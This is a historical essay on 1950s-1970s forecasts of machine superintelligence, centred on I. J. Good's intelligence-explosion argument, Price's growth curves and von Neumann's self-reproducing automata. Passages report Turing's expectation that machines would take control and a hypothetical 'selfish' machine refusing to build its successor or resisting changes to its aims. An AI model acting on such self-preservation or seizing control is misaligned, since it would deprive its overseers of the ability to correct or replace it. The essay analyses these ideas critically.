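# Early predictions of machine superintelligence in the 1960s and 1970s

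## What was known about the growth of knowledge and about thinking machines by 1960?

Most early predictions of machine superintelligence, a machine that would far surpass every human at intellectual work, were written between 1959 and the late 1970s. The best known came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that such an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Engineers and novelists took up the idea. Some hoped the machine would rescue a civilisation that could no longer absorb its own discoveries. Others feared it would rule or replace people, and a fair number thought both outcomes possible. The word "singularity", which today usually means the arrival of superhuman intelligence, entered the discussion separately, through a 1950s remark about technology in general.

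The predictions drew on two kinds of earlier work. Historians and librarians had counted journals, papers and books, and found that the totals doubled every fifteen years or so. The other work combined engineering and logic. Computers of about 1960 could prove simple theorems and learn a board game, and a decade earlier the mathematician John von Neumann had shown on paper how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Neither kind of work implied that a machine would soon outthink its makers, but anyone who took the work on machines seriously could see it as a way to cope with the growing literature.

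### The doubling of science

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, did more than anyone to measure the growth of knowledge. His interest began in the late 1940s, when he was teaching mathematics in Singapore. While his college waited for a new library, he kept its set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, which starts in 1665, in his bedroom. He stacked the volumes by decade and noticed that the height of the stacks rose exponentially (Keats 2019).

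A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage every year, as money does at compound interest. The yearly gain keeps rising because the percentage applies to a larger total each year, but the doubling time stays the same. At 5 percent a year, the total doubles in a little over fourteen years.

One of Price's first cases was the theory of determinants, a single mathematical topic whose papers the bibliographer Thomas Muir had listed. In 1951 Price fitted a curve to Muir's list. The curve starts from one paper in 1760 and doubles every 11.8 years until 1880, which makes about ten doublings and a total of more than a thousand papers. After 1880 the growth was linear, with roughly the same number of new papers each year. Price warned that the earliest part of the curve rests on some ten papers, too few for firm conclusions.

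Ten years later, in *Science Since Babylon* (1961), he turned to scientific journals as a whole. He found that their number had doubled every fifteen years and grown tenfold every half-century, a pattern which, as Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013) reports, he named the "law of exponential increase". (The two figures agree: fifty years hold three and a third doublings, and 2 to the power of 3.33 is about 10.) He also offered a mechanism. Each advance, he supposed, gives rise to further advances at a fairly constant birth rate. If N stands for the stock of knowledge and b for the birth rate, then

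dN/dt = bN, so that N(t) = N₀e^(bt), with a doubling time of (ln 2)/b.

A doubling time of fifteen years corresponds to a b of about 0.046. Price tried to explain this rate by how scientists build on one another's recent work. Price (1965) found that papers at the research front cite each other in tight clumps, each the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. In this model, knowledge grows in proportion to the amount that already exists, and b stays constant however much accumulates.

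Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* points out that Price's graph shows the number of journals founded up to each date, whether or not they survived. A running total of foundings can never fall, so the curve is smoother and higher than a count of surviving journals would be. Price recognized this difference in *The Chicago lectures*, where he put the overall growth at a factor of about 100,000 but estimated that two of every three journals had since ceased publication, leaving only about 35,000 in the world.

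Librarians had noticed the trend before him. In 1944 Fremont Rider, of Wesleyan University, projected that by 2040 Yale's library would hold about 200 million volumes on more than 6,000 miles of shelves and need over 6,000 people to catalogue the new arrivals. His projection is better read as a sign that the trend would have to change than as a forecast.

A more famous figure concerns the number of scientists. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), which Today in Science History quotes, Price estimated that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive then. This percentage follows from the doubling time alone, and it would have been the same in 1800 if the doubling time had been the same. Suppose that the running total of scientists doubles every fifteen years and that a scientist lives for forty-five years after starting work. The total doubles three times in that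 span, growing eightfold, so seven-eighths (87.5 percent) of everyone who ever entered the profession did so recently enough to be alive.

Pendlebury notes in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price traced the doubling back to the early eighteenth century but knew science could not sustain it. Price reasoned that the number of scientists was growing faster than the population and could not overtake it. Science had grown 100,000-fold in about 250 years, and another hundredfold increase would take only another hundred years. By then, he wrote, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". He called this "scientific doomsday" and placed it less than a century away.

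Price expected the curve to bend into an S, a pattern called logistic growth. The equation gains one factor, becoming dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K), where K is a ceiling. While N is small compared with K, this factor stays close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. The yearly gain peaks when N reaches half of K, then shrinks towards zero. Early on, it is hard to tell from the totals alone whether there is a ceiling, or where it is. Price thought that ceilings were already slowing growth in the United States and the Soviet Union, since highly talented people were becoming scarce and the cost of employing them was rising fast. New fields and newly scientific countries, such as Japan in the late nineteenth century, had grown faster than usual because they started from almost nothing.

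He was wrong about the world's output of papers, at least about the timing. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, describe growth well beyond the limits he foresaw. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article that Digital Scholarship excerpts, also find that publications are apparently still growing exponentially. But the number of papers is a poor measure of how much scientists discover, and it doesn't show how much any one reader can take in. People were already worried about how much one person could take in during the 1950s. In his memorial article *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), a friend of von Neumann for twenty-five years, wrote that von Neumann regretted in one of his last articles that no single brain could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of one-third of pure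 mathematics.

### What computers could do

A large scientific computer of 1960 was fast at arithmetic but short of memory. The IBM 7090, which IBM began delivering at the end of 1959, performed about 229,000 additions or 39,500 multiplications a second. Its main memory held 32,768 words of 36 bits each, enough for the text of a short novel. People had wanted the speed for long numerical problems. Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948) had predicted that problems with 100 million multiplications would not be rare, and the 7090 could do that many in a little over forty minutes.

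Runs this long raised the question of reliability, which von Neumann addressed with an example. A machine that errs once in 10¹⁰ operations will make an average of 100 errors on a problem of 10¹² operations, so its answer will be worthless. Suppose instead that three such machines are connected, compare results after every operation, and continue with the majority result. They will stop or give a wrong answer only if two of them err at the same step. The chance of that happening during the whole problem is 10¹² × 3 × 10⁻²⁰, or about one in 33 million. Von Neumann was replying to a biologist who doubted that any machine could have safeguards against as many kinds of disturbance as the nervous system survives. He argued that a designer needs to foresee only the general types of error.

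A few programs did things that people would ordinarily call thinking. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote one that played checkers. It looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It adjusted the weights by playing against another version of itself. Samuel reported in 1959 that a computer could learn in this way to beat the program's author within eight to ten hours of play. He was not a master of the game, so the standard was modest, but the result showed that a program can become more skilful than its author.

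By 1956, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had built the Logic Theorist, a program that used rules of thumb to search for proofs in logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The logician Hao Wang then programmed an IBM 704 to use a systematic procedure instead, and it proved more than 200 theorems from the same book in under three minutes of proving time. These were elementary results that logicians had known for decades.

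At the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to tell simple shapes apart from examples rather than from written rules defining the shapes. It had a grid of 400 photocells connected to artificial neurons, and it changed the strength of the connections when it gave a wrong answer.

Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, and the logician Walter Pitts had proved a theorem about networks of idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent. It showed that some finite network can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann thought this refuted the claim that no mechanism could, even in principle, perform the brain's functions, but he saw two remaining difficulties. First, he suspected that a network drawn up from a description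 of the brain's behaviour could be much larger than the brain, possibly too large to fit into the physical universe. Second, a complete description might be impossible to write. A definition of "triangle" for a machine must allow for curved sides, then for gaps in the sides, then for triangles that are only patches of shading, and the list has no clear end. He thought the shortest description of visual resemblance in general might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

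By 1960, no argument that thinking machines were impossible in principle had stood up to scrutiny, but researchers had not worked out how to get from playing checkers to general ability. The field was still young. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, the engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon (1958) called the theory of automata recent and "by no means sharply defined", and placed it on the borders of logic, computer engineering and neurophysiology.

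### Machines that outgrow their makers

The fear that machines might overtake people is older than computers. The English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863. In the passages reproduced in Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Butler argues that people are creating their own successors. Every day they give machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, which will be to machines what intellect has been to humanity. Over ages, people will become "the inferior race". Butler proposed destroying every machine, but he was a satirist, and it is unclear how seriously he meant this. In his account people make all the improvements, and the process is slow rather than runaway.

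In 1948 von Neumann set out, with some sympathy, a common-sense objection to the whole idea. If machine A can build machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B, plus the equipment to interpret the description and do the work. A should therefore be more complicated than B, and complexity should decrease along a line of machines that build machines. Indiana University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that industry fits this pattern, since complicated factories make simpler goods. But organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and complexity has even increased over long stretches of evolution. Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could do the same without logical contradiction.

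Von Neumann started from Alan Turing's universal machine. Turing had shown that a finite string of symbols can describe any computing machine, and that the universal machine can read such a description and behave exactly as the described machine would. It can imitate a machine twice its size because the extra complexity is in the description on its tape. Von Neumann applied the same principle to automata that build objects instead of writing symbols. These automata float in a reservoir of loose parts, of about a dozen elementary kinds, and put the parts together. The construction takes five steps.

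1. Automaton A builds whatever machine an instruction I describes. A can build something larger than itself, because a larger product simply requires a longer instruction.
2. Automaton B copies any instruction, in the way that a duplicator copies a punched tape. It does not interpret what it copies.
3. A control mechanism C runs A and B in order. It makes A build the machine that I describes, makes B copy I, inserts the copy into the new machine, and turns the result loose.
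4. Call the combination of A, B and C by the single letter D, and write the instruction I_D that describes D.
5. Insert I_D into D, and call the result E. When E runs, A builds a new D, B copies I_D, and C puts the copy in place. The product is another E.

Such a scheme risks an endless regress, because a machine that contains its own full description would also need a description of that description. E avoids this because I_D describes only D, and D is complete before I_D exists. A follows the instruction as a recipe, and B copies it. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene.

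Small changes to E mattered more for the later predictions than E itself. If the instruction describes D together with some further machine F, the automaton reproduces itself and also makes an F. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, credits von Neumann with the first appearance of the idea of a self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose factory. A random alteration to the part of the instruction that describes D is usually fatal. But if the alteration is in the part that describes F, the automaton still reproduces and its descendants make a different by-product, F′, so alterations can be inherited, as mutations are.

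Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain minimum level of complication can only make simpler ones, while those above it can reproduce themselves or build "higher entities". He developed the idea in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. According to the passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, above the critical size the building of automata by automata "if properly arranged, can become explosive", and each automaton can produce others more complex and more capable than itself.

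This comes very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann had shown that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but his 1948 lecture gave no figure for the threshold and no finished measure of complication. He described his results as very crude steps towards such a measure. Complication also differs from intelligence, since a coral reef is complicated without being intelligent. In his construction, a better machine always requires a better instruction, which must come from an outside designer or from blind mutation, never from the automaton's own reasoning. Good added that possibility in 1959, when he proposed that the machine do the design work.

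In 1952 McCulloch retold von Neumann's argument and added learning to it. A machine that could assemble a copy of itself and also learn, he wrote, could make other machines better adapted to its surroundings, and keep doing so as the surroundings changed. The improvement would then come from the machine itself. McCulloch was thinking of adaptation, however, and did not suggest that each generation would improve faster than the one before.

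Turing reached the more alarming conclusion without relying on self-reproduction. In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory" (1951), he discussed how computers might learn and extend their abilities. He thought it probable that, once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", whereas Butler had allowed ages. Turing added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He based this on machines' ability to learn, and did not argue that cleverer machines would build still cleverer ones.

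### The word "singularity"

Ulam's memorial article on von Neumann also contains a sentence that later writers have often quoted. It appears between remarks on the value of abstract science and on von Neumann's sense of humour. Ulam recalls a conversation about how technology and people's way of life were changing faster and faster. These changes seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

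Ulam's one-sentence account gives no date and leaves it unclear which of the two men used the word "singularity". It concerns technology and ways of life, and does not mention computers or machines more intelligent than people. In *Technological Singularity*, the essay that tied the word to superhuman intelligence, Vinge (1993) concedes that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. When Ulam (1957) sent a first draft to Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, he explained that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline, although he would have time to make changes. Von Neumann's predictions were also not always right. Ulam praises his forecasts of the Second World War but adds that he then expected another calamity almost at once, which did not come.

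In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite or otherwise breaks down. An essential singularity is an extreme case, near which the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam reports no equation, so the term was probably a figure of speech. It also does not fit Price's exponential curves, which grow without limit but are finite at every date. To reach infinity at a particular date, a quantity must grow faster than exponentially, as in the hyperbolic curves that some researchers soon fitted to world population.

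### Population, knowledge and intelligence

"Explosion" was a popular word in these years, and writers often treated three different processes as one. The population explosion is an increase in the number of people, driven by parents. The knowledge explosion is the rapid growth of scientific literature and discovery, driven by scientists building on each other's work. Price expected it to slow because it depends on the population for new scientists. Anyone could check both kinds of growth against census records and library counts of journals.

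In 1960 there were no records of an intelligence explosion, the runaway growth in designers' ability that Good expected once machines could design better machines than people can. In such an explosion, b in Price's equation, the rate at which knowledge produces more knowledge, would rise with each generation of machines instead of staying constant. The growth of knowledge could also stop depending on a supply of talented people. The number of journals had doubled every fifteen years since the early eighteenth century with no machine involved, so even the steepest growth in publications is not evidence that a machine can improve its own design. The closest example of such self-improvement in 1960 was Samuel's program, which could adjust the weights in its scoring formula but could not rewrite the rest of itself.

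## What exactly did I. J. Good argue?

Samuel's program got better at checkers, but people still designed both the program and the computer that ran it. I. J. Good wanted to know what would happen once a machine could do that design work better than its designers. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. A few pages later, he argued in three sentences that it would set off an "intelligence explosion". He had been working towards this argument since 1951. Most of the monograph is about the brain, because he thought building the first machine would be the hard part.

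Good, born in London in 1916, earned a mathematics doctorate at Cambridge and won the Cambridgeshire chess championship in 1939. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) describes him as the main statistician at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in teams led by the chess champion Hugh Alexander, the mathematician Max Newman and Turing. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he started in Hut 8, where Turing's group worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. The codebreakers used early computing machines and Bayesian statistics, a method of updating probabilities as evidence comes in. Good later used the same method in his theory of how the brain remembers.

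### From a book review to an explosion

In 1965 Good cited three of his own earlier pieces as sources for the idea of an intelligence explosion. The first is his 1951 review of the physicist Douglas Hartree's book on calculating machines. Hartree had left open the "exciting" question of whether machines would ever think for themselves. Good replied that if future machines could do so, then presumably machines designed before 1948 could too, though inconveniently, since the problem was to find a suitable program. He added that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to their superior once it could do its own programming. Such a machine could become "a modern oracle". Good had already identified the ability on which his later argument depends, but he didn't suggest in the review that one machine would lead to a better one.

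In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) added the idea of an "explosion". He gave the lecture at IBM in December 1958, while working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service, and most of it assesses Rosenblatt's perceptrons. He was not very impressed. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn his own theorems, and nobody had properly reported the experiments. The first contribution Good listed was a well-chosen name, which had brought in publicity and a $100,000 grant. In the second-to-last paragraph, he supposed that someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought this might lead to "a Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on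 how the machines handled it.

Good's lecture ends with a claim about speed that he did not develop in 1962 or 1965. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to a "critical size". If so, very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He valued the attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The critical size resembles von Neumann's threshold of complication, below which automata can build only simpler automata, although Good's threshold concerned usefulness rather than reproduction.

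Earlier in the lecture, Good had defined learning in a way that comes close to recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it changes the procedure in response to experience and tends to make it better. The method of changing the procedure is also a procedure, which Good called type II, and type II learning improves that method. The series can continue without limit. Samuel's program learned only in the first sense, because Samuel had fixed the rule by which it adjusted its weights. Good did not connect this hierarchy with the explosion he described near the end of the lecture. He conjectured that the successive layers of the brain's cortex might correspond to higher and higher types of learning.

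The 1962 version appeared in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, Mayne and Maynard Smith, 1962), an anthology of what its editors called "partly-baked ideas" from physicists, biologists and engineers. In the opening piece, Good remarked that it is often better to be "stimulating and wrong than boring and right". His own contribution on AI, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, is in that spirit and includes jokes. In it, he described a route to the first machine, guessed that it would arrive in 1978, and took up several objections. He explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed before. He thought medicine and information retrieval would make giant strides every month.

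Good's 1965 monograph grew out of two talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. It introduced and defined the word "ultraintelligent", recast the idea of an intelligence explosion as something like a proof, and connected that idea to a theory of how brains work.

### The argument of 1965

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Someone will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
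2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. A machine that far surpasses people at design can design a machine better than itself.
4. Therefore there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more likely than not that the first premise would come true within the twentieth century. He stated the second outright and reduced the third to the remark that the machine "could design even better machines". He wrote that the explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

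The third premise has some force. If the best human designers can build a machine that is a much better designer than they are, one would expect it to produce something better than they did, which means better than itself. But the definition compares the machine with any one person, and a group will build it. Good expected a large effort, in which many people would have "talked big" and others "built small" before the machine reached the drawing board. The finished machine could be a better designer than each of its builders and still be worse than all of them working together. Good had part of an answer in his 1962 essay, where he pointed out that several machines could exchange thoughts directly and act as one, while human committees have to rely on speech. But this requires several machines, and he expected even one to be extremely expensive.

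Good also treated machine design as a single ability, though in practice it includes inventing components, writing programs, finding faults in prototypes, and getting the machine manufactured. His definition covers all of this, because an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at everything intellectual, but this moves the difficulty back into the first premise. A machine that was superhuman at nine of the ten skills required would not be ultraintelligent, and its progress would depend on how fast people could supply the tenth.

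A second assumption is that each step makes the next one possible. Even if the first machine designs a better one, the better one may not be able to do the same. If it is twice as good a designer, but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, progress slows or stops. Some improvements may also need long experiments, however clever the designer is. Good recognised this for human designers, and warned that without advances in theory the amount of experimentation "might be prohibitive". He did not ask whether the same would be true of the machines.

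The argument also works only if the gains do not shrink quickly. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, its successor adds 1/2, the next adds 1/4, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, so all three premises can hold at every step, yet no machine reaches 2. If each generation is instead 50 percent better than the last, the ability after ten generations is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 times the original. If every generation takes equally long to design, this is ordinary exponential growth, the kind that Price found in journals. It becomes faster than exponential only if better designers also finish sooner. Good gave no figures for the gains or for the time between generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much later writer who began from the same paragraph, treated the returns on this kind of reinvestment as an open problem.

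Good's 1962 definition makes his claim easier to support. It requires only that an explosion be much faster than anything in the history of science, not that it go on forever or reach infinity. Since the scientific literature took about fifteen years to double, a few generations of good gains in quick succession might be enough. Even so, "unquestionably" is too strong, because the premises show only that an explosion could happen. Whether it would happen depends on quantities that Good left out.

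### From a lizard to a baby Newton

In 1962 Good proposed that work on the first machine start far below human intelligence. He argued that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so most of the work of making a human must already have been done in making simpler animals. He concluded that the main problem was to build or program a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which is "totally unable to play draughts" (checkers). Computers could already play draughts, so his choice of animal implies that the skills people find impressive may be easier to mechanise than the ones they share with lizards.

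From there he expected the work to go as follows.

1. Build a machine with a small lizard's latent intelligence.
2. At many times the expense, build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby.
3. Spend a small percentage more, and reach "the level of the baby Newton and better".
4. Educate it as one would educate a child, at first by demonstration, with reward and punishment, and later by talking to it as well.
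5. Teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

The explosion begins at the fifth step. Until then, people do all the designing. The fourth step may take years because the machine starts with talent but no knowledge. In the monograph, Good added that the machine would need to be very good with ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

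By 1965, Good placed the main difficulty at a higher level of intelligence than he had before. He thought the way a newborn child becomes familiar with objects and the sounds of speech was more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development. If he was right, most of the struggle would lie in building a machine as intelligent as an ape.

Evolutionary time is a doubtful measure of difficulty. In the 1959 lecture, Good himself had called natural evolution extremely wasteful and blind, and a blind process can take a billion years to do something an engineer would find easy. His claim that the third step would be cheap is more plausible. In the same lecture, he noted that a chimpanzee has almost as many neurons in its cortex as a person, which suggests that going from an ape's brain to a human one takes few extra parts. But it also suggests that the difference lies in how the parts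 are arranged. If so, money alone would not be enough for the last step, because someone would have to discover the arrangement.

### The subassembly theory

Good took the psychologist Donald Hebb's cell-assembly theory as a design to imitate. The theory explains a thought as the joint activity of a large group of neurons. As Good described it, the neurons in an assembly keep one another firing for about half a second and meanwhile reduce activity in the rest of the cortex, so only one assembly dominates at a time. An assembly might stand for a word or a familiar phrase, and a ten-second spoken sentence would correspond to about twenty assemblies in a row. Between firings, an assembly exists only as a pattern of strong connections between neurons, and learning changes the strengths of the connections.

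Good modified the theory by adding subassemblies, which are smaller groups of neurons with denser connections among themselves. They keep firing after their assembly has broken up, typically for about ten seconds and sometimes for minutes. Two assemblies may share subassemblies, and these form most of the association between the two corresponding ideas. In his version, a person's next thought depends on the evidence of the senses, the currently dominant assembly, and all the subassemblies still active from earlier thoughts. Good suggested that the active subassemblies are what people call preconscious thought.

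Good's subassemblies could explain how the mathematician A. C. Aitken was able to recite several hundred digits of π from memory. Suppose that Aitken's brain had one assembly for each of the ten digits. The current digit could not determine the next one, because each digit is followed by different digits in different places. The last six digits would be enough if, as Good assumed, no run of six occurs twice in the first 500 places. For example, 415926 is always followed by 5 there. If each assembly leaves behind subassemblies that die out after different lengths of time, the ones still active at any moment record which digits came up recently and in what order. Together they determine the next digit. The theory suggests a test, because Aitken should fail if he recited so slowly that too many subassemblies had died out.

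Good tried to put numbers on the theory by comparing the brain with a filing system for punched cards. Each card has N positions, and each of the m index terms that describe a document gets holes in v positions chosen at random. The share of positions without a hole is then about (1 − v/N)^m. The cards allow the greatest variety of patterns when half of the positions have holes, which gives

(1 − v/N)^m = 1/2, so that v/N = 1 − 2^(−1/m).

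He took m to be 20, on the grounds that twenty questions is a reasonably fair game. The formula then gives about 0.034, so each word would occupy about a thirtieth of the cortex. Good admitted that this was not much better than a guess. But it implies that if assemblies overlap at random in a cortex of five billion neurons, six of them will have about seven neurons in common, and seven will usually have none. The brain could therefore directly register the relationships among about six ideas, but hardly more.

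Hebb's student P. M. Milner had found a fault in Hebb's original version. Without some inhibition, an assembly would spread until it filled the whole cortex, leaving room for only one thought. Milner proposed that neurons inhibit their neighbours. Good preferred a central control deeper in the brain that works like a thermostat, sending out more inhibition as total activity rises and encouraging activity when it falls.

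### Why meaning would save money

Good had an engineering reason for including a theory of meaning in his plan for a machine. People often remember what a passage meant long after reading it, but seldom how it was worded. He explained this by analogy with a telegraph line, where pulses arrive distorted and the equipment replaces each one with a clean pulse of the kind it most resembles. This step, called regeneration, loses detail but leaves less to store and pass on. A listener does the same when she replaces a sound with a word, and then a sentence with its meaning.

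Good calculated how much a brain saves by storing meanings instead of wordings. Suppose that each proposition can be worded in a hundred ways. A brain that stored every wording separately would need a hundred times the storage it would need for the meanings alone. If N pairs of propositions are associated in memory, each pair corresponds to 100 × 100 pairs of wordings, so the brain would also need 10,000N links instead of N. The hundred was "a pure guess", but any large number leads to the same conclusion. A machine too expensive to waste its parts would have to store meanings in some physical form, as a brain does.

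He also proposed a formula for the meaning of a statement S. Let A be an assembly that might fire next, and let C stand for the hearer's recent thoughts and state of mind. To a first approximation, the meaning of S to that hearer is the set of values, for every A and C, of

log [P(A | C, told S) / P(A | C, told that S is false)].

Good defined a statement's meaning as the difference it makes to the hearer's later thoughts, compared with hearing its denial. He considered comparing it with hearing nothing, but then the result would depend on whether the hearer already believed the statement, and he thought belief should have little to do with meaning. Nobody could measure all the probabilities in this definition, but Good expected that nobody would have to, because an artificial neural network could learn meanings as a child does, through reward and punishment, before anyone had solved the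 philosophical problem of meaning.

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on his theory of the brain, since he declined even to guess what principles the later machines would use. The theory matters for the argument's first premise and for the price of the machine.

### Parallel parts and their price

Good used "ultraparallel" to describe a machine with a vast number of parts working at the same time. The computers of his day carried out their instructions essentially one after another. One reason he expected something different was human memory. Neurons are too slow to search a person's memories one at a time, so he thought the brain must search them all at once, much as someone finds a doctor in a crowded theatre by calling out. A conventional machine would struggle to do the same. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, and a computer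 that recalled words by association would have to keep long lists of these pairs and compare them one by one. Good also thought it wasteful to leave most of a machine's parts idle.

His other reason rested on a count of the brain's parts, which he had first used in 1962 to explain the machine's price. Good assumed a cortex of about ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. That made a trillion dendrites to imitate. But electronic parts would soon be about a million times as fast as neurons, so he thought he might have overestimated the cost.

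Good did not calculate how many parts this speed would save. If one fast part could replace a million slow ones by doing their work in turn, ten thousand parts could replace ten billion neurons, and a million parts could replace the trillion dendrites. The machine would still need as much memory, however, because between turns it has to store the state of every neuron and the strength of every connection, then retrieve them when needed.

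In 1965 the same comparison led him to the parallel design. Neurons need about a millisecond to recover after firing, so they can fire at most about a thousand times a second. Good was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, which gives the factor of a million. He now estimated that the cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, the junctions where neurons meet. At a thousand synapses per neuron, the total is five trillion, and dividing by the computer's millionfold speed advantage leaves five million parts that must work at once. One speaker at a conference had put the number of synapses at 300,000 per neuron, which would raise the result to 1.5 billion. Good's conclusion that the machine would need "millions of units capable of parallel operation" fits the lower figure.

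Good was less certain of this than he sounded in his summary. He thought the brain might perform far more operations than necessary, because neurons are unreliable and their work has to overlap. A machine built from reliable parts might need fewer. He suggested connecting artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and learning would make the tuning more precise.

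Good thought that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. This was a thousand times the $100 million he had given as an example in 1959. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million before the machine existed. He suggested that better design could lower the cost, because a well-designed machine with a billion components might be as teachable as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. At ten dollars a component, the first would cost ten billion dollars and the second a hundred trillion, so in practice only the first was possible. He never justified the two component counts, but they show how much he expected from design, the skill that the intelligence explosion depends on.

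### The objections Good considered

The physicist B. V. Bowden, who had edited the computing book *Faster Than Thought*, said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a bad investment. But he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent machine, and nobody can produce an ultraintelligent person at any price. His reply works if the factor of two is roughly right, and even a factor of a hundred might be acceptable for a machine that could then design cheaper ones, but it fails if the extra ability depends on an idea that nobody has had. Good's only support on this point was his general view that the early stages are the hard ones. In the same section he mentioned the whale, but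 could only joke that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. A whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to get more intelligence by paying for more neurons.

Another objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good had already considered a "selfish" machine of this kind in 1962 and had given the same reply. People could let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger, and by acquiring new equipment it might gradually change "out of all recognition". This answers the story's objection, since a machine that upgrades itself keeps its job. But a machine might have other reasons to refuse. If it wanted to stay as it was, or to keep its present aims, changing out of all recognition would be no better than being replaced. Growth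 is also a more limited improvement than a new design, and Good knew of a reason why growth might not work.

In a note, Good considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling. He suggested that a brain, natural or artificial, with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise properly and become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can be too large. That would explain why genius seems close to madness, and why people are not much cleverer than they are. But Good found other explanations more acceptable. For the first, he noted that geniuses and madmen often suffered ill-treatment when young. For the second, he suggested that the neuron may already be as small as it can be without its signals getting lost in noise, and that a bigger head would make people top-heavy. He concluded that it was "odds on" that no ceiling exists. If there was one, he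 hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

These explanations show that the size of the human head is weak evidence for a ceiling, because neck strain does not limit a machine. They do not show that networks of any size can be organised. Good was justified in saying "odds on", which only means more likely than not, but that does not support the word "unquestionably", which he used in the same essay and again in 1965.

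His associate editor, Alan Mayne, added a different doubt in square brackets at the end of the essay, which includes no reply from Good. He suggested that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them, and that human scientists might have an advantage where the clues come from experiences that no one can translate into machine language. His example, psychical research, is a poor one because the lack of results there may mean that there is nothing to find. But his general point is serious because it is a reason to doubt the assumption that gains do not shrink.

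Good also did not reply to R. A. Fairthorne, who had written to warn him that experiments with artificial neural networks may be very misleading if the networks have too few components. Mechanical engineers have the same problem with scale models. A small model of a bridge can be strong enough when the full-sized bridge would collapse, because weight grows with the cube of the length and the strength of a beam only with the square. Good reported the warning in a note, apparently attached to his remark that he might have overestimated the cost.

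It fits Good's idea of a critical size, by which he had meant that a network that does nothing useful when it is small may still succeed when it is large. But it also makes the first machine much harder to plan. If small networks are a poor guide to large ones, nobody can check the design cheaply before paying for the full machine. By 1965 Good had partly accepted this. He still expected researchers to begin with small experiments, but he wrote that they would need a theory for scaling the brain's measurements down to a model with fewer parts, and he offered only "a very tentative example" of one.

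## Why was such a machine expected to save humanity?

Good gave his reason for wanting an ultraintelligent machine in the first sentence of the 1965 monograph, which says that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". His argument for an intelligence explosion does not explain why anyone should want one. The sentence means that humanity will not survive without the machine, and that a machine built too late will not help. To support this claim, someone would have to name a danger that could end humanity, show that people with ordinary computers could not deal with that danger, and explain how the machine would.

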